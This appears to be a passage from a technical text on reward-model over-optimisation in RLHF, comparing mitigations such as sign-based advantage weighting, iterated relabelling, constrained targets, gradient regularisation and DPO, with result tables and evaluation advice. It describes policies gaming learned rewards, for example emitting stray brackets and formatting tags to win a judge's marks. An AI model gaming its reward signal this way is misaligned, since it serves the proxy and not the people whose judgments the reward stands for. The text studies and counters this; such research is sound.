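Training several reward models takes extra computation. Ono and colleagues' method, mentioned earlier in connection with near ties, needs only one. They calculate how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of a reply's advantage.

Since a reply's score comes from multiplying its internal state h by the output weights v, the advantage of reply j in a group is v · (h_j − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average internal state. The smallest change to v that brings this advantage to zero has length

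Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε is the size of error the developer wants to guard against. Suppose two replies both have an advantage of 0.5, but their internal states are 1 unit and 5 units from the group average. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε at 0.2, the first advantage shrinks to 0.3 and the second becomes −0.5. An unusual reply therefore needs a larger advantage before training reinforces it, and if its advantage is too small, training makes it less likely.

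Ono and colleagues set ε separately for each batch, so that a chosen share of replies falls below it. They compared the method with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, and with a variance-penalised ensemble of three smaller reward models. The table shows how often a gold model or GPT-4.1 nano preferred the policy's reply to a reference reply.

| Task and policy | Fine-tuned only | GRPO | Ensemble | Sign-based weights |
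|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Requests, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Requests, Qwen 2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

On everyday requests, plain GRPO made both policies worse, while the weighted version improved them, although the larger policy's gain is within the variation between runs. The ensemble did much worse than the results of Coste and colleagues suggest. It had three members instead of five and was used with a different training algorithm, but larger reward models did not fix its poor performance on the smallest summarisation policy.

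The new method adds almost no time per step. In the smallest summarisation setting, it also did better than perfectly timed early stopping would have, because plain GRPO's gold score peaked at about 100 nats and never reached the weighted policy's final score. During training, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own replies fell towards 50% with plain GRPO but stayed around 60% with the new weights, which was evidently enough for the policy to keep improving.

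The method still needs a KL penalty. With β at 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without the new weights. The advantage over GRPO also shrank as the reward model was trained on more comparisons. Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method that gave the highest win rate under the gold model. A team training a counselling policy would need human ratings to make this choice. A firmly learned mistake can also have a large Δ. If a reward model consistently gives much higher scores to longer replies, no small change to its output layer will reverse that preference.

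### Fresh labels for the current policy

When a reward model fails because the policy's replies have changed, the most direct remedy is to ask people to compare the current replies and train a new reward model. Reweighting old comparisons, as described earlier, avoids the need to collect new ones, but it can't supply judgments about replies that hardly appear in the old data.

Gao and colleagues used their formula for the gold score to estimate how much repeated labelling could help. Recall that a PPO run covering a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, gains d(a − b log d). Suppose that the developer splits the same distance into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round then gains (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and adding up the k rounds gives

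R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

Splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds, with fresh labels for each, adds b · d · log k to the gain. In the earlier example, with a = 1, b = 0.5 and a total distance of 5, one round would gain 0.98, two would gain 2.71 and four would gain 4.44. Fresh labels help because each reward model only has to guide the policy over a short distance. However, they don't change a, so they don't remove errors that reduce the gain from the start.

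The derivation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Both are doubtful over many rounds, since a policy that has already improved should have less left to gain. The formula also implies that the maximum gain grows in proportion to k, which can't continue indefinitely. Gao and colleagues warn that the result can only hold up to some number of rounds.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF, using PPO to train a 410-million-parameter policy on everyday requests. Before each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared replies that the latest policy had written for 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy reward model.

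The gold score improved over successive rounds, but the gains were small after the third for most versions of the method. In the first round, the score fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence if each round restarted from the fine-tuned model. This was true even when the reward model learned only from the newest 1,000 comparisons, so the improvement didn't depend on having more data. This result is good evidence that outdated training data contributed to the original collapse. Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked better still, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Every version still showed some over-optimisation after four rounds.

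The best procedure differed from the one in Gao and colleagues' calculation, where each round starts from the previous round's policy. When Wolf and colleagues did this and sampled comparisons from all the rounds, the policy over-optimised early and never recovered. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. A policy that has stopped writing varied replies gives raters little to choose between and PPO little to learn from. Starting each round from a blend of older and newer weights helped on average, but the most severely collapsed runs did not recover.

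At the price Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers, 1,000 comparisons would cost about $300 per round. Clinicians or professional writers would cost much more. The experiment also assumes that labels stay correct as the policy changes, because the gold model defines what is correct. Human evaluators may become less reliable. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators approved more wrong answers after PPO than before, and a new reward model trained on such judgments would reinforce the errors.

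### Stopping early and capping each reward

A developer can also keep the reward model and optimise against it less. The simplest way is to ask people to rate the policy's outputs at regular intervals and stop training when the ratings fall. Early stopping doesn't raise the best quality the policy reaches, and each check costs money. More preference data doesn't delay the stopping point by much either. Under the rule Aouad and colleagues propose, doubling the comparisons would add only log 2, or about 0.7 nats, to the KL budget for methods such as best-of-n sampling.

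Stopping is harder to time when the reward combines several scores. A counselling reward might add a score for warmth to one for practical advice, and the policy may start to exploit one of them while the other is still a useful guide. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, give each component its own target, set at the level beyond which raising it further makes replies worse. In their most successful version, the policy stays as close as it can to the reference model while bringing every component to its target. PPO maximises

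−KL(π ‖ π_ref) + Σ μ_i · (average of component i − target i)

The weights μ_i change during training. For example, the weight on warmth rises when warmth is below its target and falls when warmth is above it. If the weight becomes negative, training discourages further warmth.

The team trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One component of the reward measured word overlap with the real next line, and the other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking or informing. The team estimated quality with an average of other automatic measures. When PPO maximised either component alone, this average rose and then fell. The best pair of target scores for the components differed from the scores at which the average peaked in those separate runs, because the components were correlated.

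Training with these targets produced better results than PPO with fixed weights, and the results held up better when the team trained for three times as long. Raising or lowering the targets by 10% made the results worse. Finding the targets took ten training runs, although a search that adjusted them within a single, longer run also performed well. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* adapts the method to a single learned reward model, first training without a KL penalty to find where the gold score peaks.

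The experiment used a small model, no human judges and only two components. A policy can also reach a target average in undesirable ways. If the target for warmth is 2, it could write half its replies coldly at 0 and half effusively at 4. Finding the targets also still requires measuring true quality.

### Steering away from sharp peaks

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to keep the policy where the reward model is more likely to be right. They maximise

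average proxy reward − γ · ‖gradient‖²

The gradient measures how steeply the average reward changes with the policy's weights, and γ sets how strongly training avoids steep regions. The aim is to end on a broad plateau instead of a narrow peak, so that small changes to the policy hardly affect the reward.

Their argument assumes that true quality changes only gradually between similar replies, so if a reward model gives two similar replies very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. They prove that a flatter maximum makes such pairs rarer for a simplified policy that chooses points in a continuous space. They also prove that the reward model's excess loss on the policy's replies is at least proportional to how often such pairs occur.

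To calculate the penalty, the program takes a small trial step along the gradient, measures the gradient again on the same replies, and uses the difference between the two gradients. In one set of experiments, this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the replies took more than seven seconds.

On everyday requests, a 3-billion-parameter policy had a win rate of 59.2% with the gradient penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. For two smaller policies, the gradient penalty's lead over the KL penalty was only 1.6 percentage points. GPT-4.1 nano provided both the training preferences and the final judgments. The benefit was larger when a small judge model marked answers to school mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy started at 37.5% accuracy and ended at 1.9% without regularisation, 55.5% with a KL penalty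 and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. Policies trained without regularisation learned to write stray brackets and formatting tags that earned higher marks.

Ackermann and colleagues use the same idea to explain why it helps to move the KL penalty's reference point during training, which accounted for most of the gain in one of the reweighting experiments. In theory, several such moves lead to the same best policy as a weaker fixed penalty. But in their main summarisation test, moving the reference point raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed penalty matched it. The result can therefore depend on how training proceeds as well as on which policy is best in theory. Late in each stage, after the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model scored the policy's replies more accurately.

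The assumption that similar replies deserve similar scores is a weakness in tasks where small changes in wording matter. Changing "surprised" to "annoyed" ruins the eyebrow joke, so a reward model would be right to score the two versions very differently, and a penalty on steepness could steer the policy away from the good one. Ackermann and colleagues recognise a similar problem in mathematics, where only one final answer may be correct. Their method still raised a small policy's accuracy there from 52.1% to 56.2% when a program checked the answers, so it can help even when the assumption doesn't hold. The experiments don't include jokes, stories or counselling.

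A reward model's error can also stay nearly constant across similar replies. If the model overrates every reply that opens with "Okay", for example, rewording the rest barely changes the error. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favour such flat but wrong regions, though they did not observe this in their experiments.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) might seem to avoid the problem, but it still learns a reward implicitly. Rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty turns any policy into a scoring rule:

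implicit reward = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

DPO adjusts the policy until these scores predict the raters' choices.

Rafailov and colleagues trained summarisation policies of three sizes with DPO and two related methods, using seven values of β for each. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell with all three methods, as described earlier, and the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to PPO also fitted these results well. When β allowed a lot of drift, the policies often performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two replies instead of pushing them ever further apart, was less prone to the decline, and its largest policy showed little or none.

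The cause differs from the one in PPO, because ordinary DPO never samples from the policy during training and so doesn't search for new replies that earn a high score. But a DPO policy can satisfy the comparisons and still write a reply that nobody judged, as in the earlier example with three possible replies. The same can happen when raters disagree. Suppose the reference model writes three replies equally often and two raters split over the first two. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever the policy writes those two equally often. It could write each of them half the time, or each only 1% of the time and the third reply the other 98%.

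Later results also give little reason to think that removing the reward model solves the problem. In the summarisation tests by Ackermann and colleagues, DPO had a lower win rate than GRPO for all four policies, by 0.5 to 16.3 percentage points. Moving the reference point, which helped three of the four GRPO policies, made little difference to DPO. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats the two methods as equivalent only under certain conditions and analyses a version of RLHF with a separate constraint for each comparison. Such constraints could stop a policy from violating the comparisons in the data, but they can't provide judgments about replies that nobody compared.

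### Why accuracy is a poor warning

A rising training score can't reveal over-optimisation. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is also a limited guide, because a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak relationship between scores on existing reward-model benchmarks and PPO results, as did an earlier study by Ivison and colleagues (2024). Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward and the quality of the policy's summaries.

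An invented example shows how this can happen. Reward model X ranks 90% of test pairs correctly, but all its mistakes overrate padded replies. Reward model Y ranks 80% correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to any feature that a policy could learn to produce. When a policy is trained against X with PPO, it learns to pad, and X is soon wrong about most of what the policy writes. With Y, the mistakes partly cancel out. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the scores, which determined the outcome of the heavy-tailed experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

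Kim and colleagues looked for tests that would give a better warning of over-optimisation. They used each of 14 existing reward models to select among up to 1,024 answers to mathematics problems. To measure how badly a reward model misled the selection, they divided the area between the gold and proxy curves by the area under the gold curve. This measure is broader than strict over-optimisation, because the curves can separate without quality falling. It still predicted results after PPO well, explaining more than 70% of the variation between reward models. But calculating it for one reward model took over 500,000 scored answers, so the team compared 16 less demanding tests to see which matched the measure most closely.

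| Test | Variation in the measure explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| One human-written solution against one wrong solution from an early version of GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| One correct answer in three styles against one wrong answer in three styles | 0.41 |
| One correct machine-written solution against one wrong answer from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Three correct and three wrong answers from various models, averaged over all nine pairs | 0.89 |
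| The same six answers, counted as a success only if every correct one beats every wrong one | 0.94 |

These figures are for one of the study's two policies, and the other gave the same ranking. The first test failed partly because the human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones were much longer, so a reward model could often pick the right answer by its style. Using answers from many models helped because a policy can make many kinds of mistakes.

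The test with the highest figure in the table did not predict PPO results best. The tests that matched the measure most closely explained about 74% of the variation after PPO, while the best predictor explained more than 83%. Kim and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law and advise against designing a benchmark only to match their measure. They also tried their approach on code and safety. In safety, it ranked the reward models in roughly the right order, but the linear relationship was not statistically significant. A test for stories or counselling would first need experts to agree on which replies are good.

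### What to measure before stopping

Suppose a team is training a counselling policy and wants to know whether to continue. With a rubric, the self-internalization gap might provide a signal with little extra work, but a learned preference score has no established equivalent. The team needs people to compare the current policy's replies with those of the best earlier version, on new prompts and without knowing which is which. The earlier version is needed because comparing current replies only with one another would not reveal a fault they all share, such as a stock opening.

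The number of comparisons needed depends on the smallest decline the team wants to detect. If the current policy would win 45% of the time, the team needs about 780 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the decline and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it would win 48% of the time, the team needs about 4,900. Repeating the test at ten points in training raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 40%, so the team should confirm an apparent peak or decline with new prompts.

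The team can use a separate set of comparisons to check whether the reward model is still useful. People choose between two current replies to the same prompt, and the team measures how often they choose the higher-scoring one. When the scores differ by 2 points, people should choose the higher-scoring reply about 88% of the time. If they choose it only 60% of the time, the score difference is too large, and if they choose it less than half the time, training on that difference makes the replies worse. People agree less about close pairs, so the team should also record how often two people agree about the same pair.

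Ordinary raters may share the reward model's mistakes, so clinicians should review a smaller sample, with more time and access to the full conversations. They should score safety, warmth and relevance separately, because an average could hide a decline in one of them. Someone also has to compare replies to many different patients, because a phrase that seems kind in one conversation can be repeated in most of them.

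If the current policy no longer beats the best earlier version, the team should go back to that version, even if the reward is still rising. If people still choose the higher-scoring of two current replies, the reward model may only need a correction for a fault that all the replies share. If they don't, the team needs new comparisons before it trains further.
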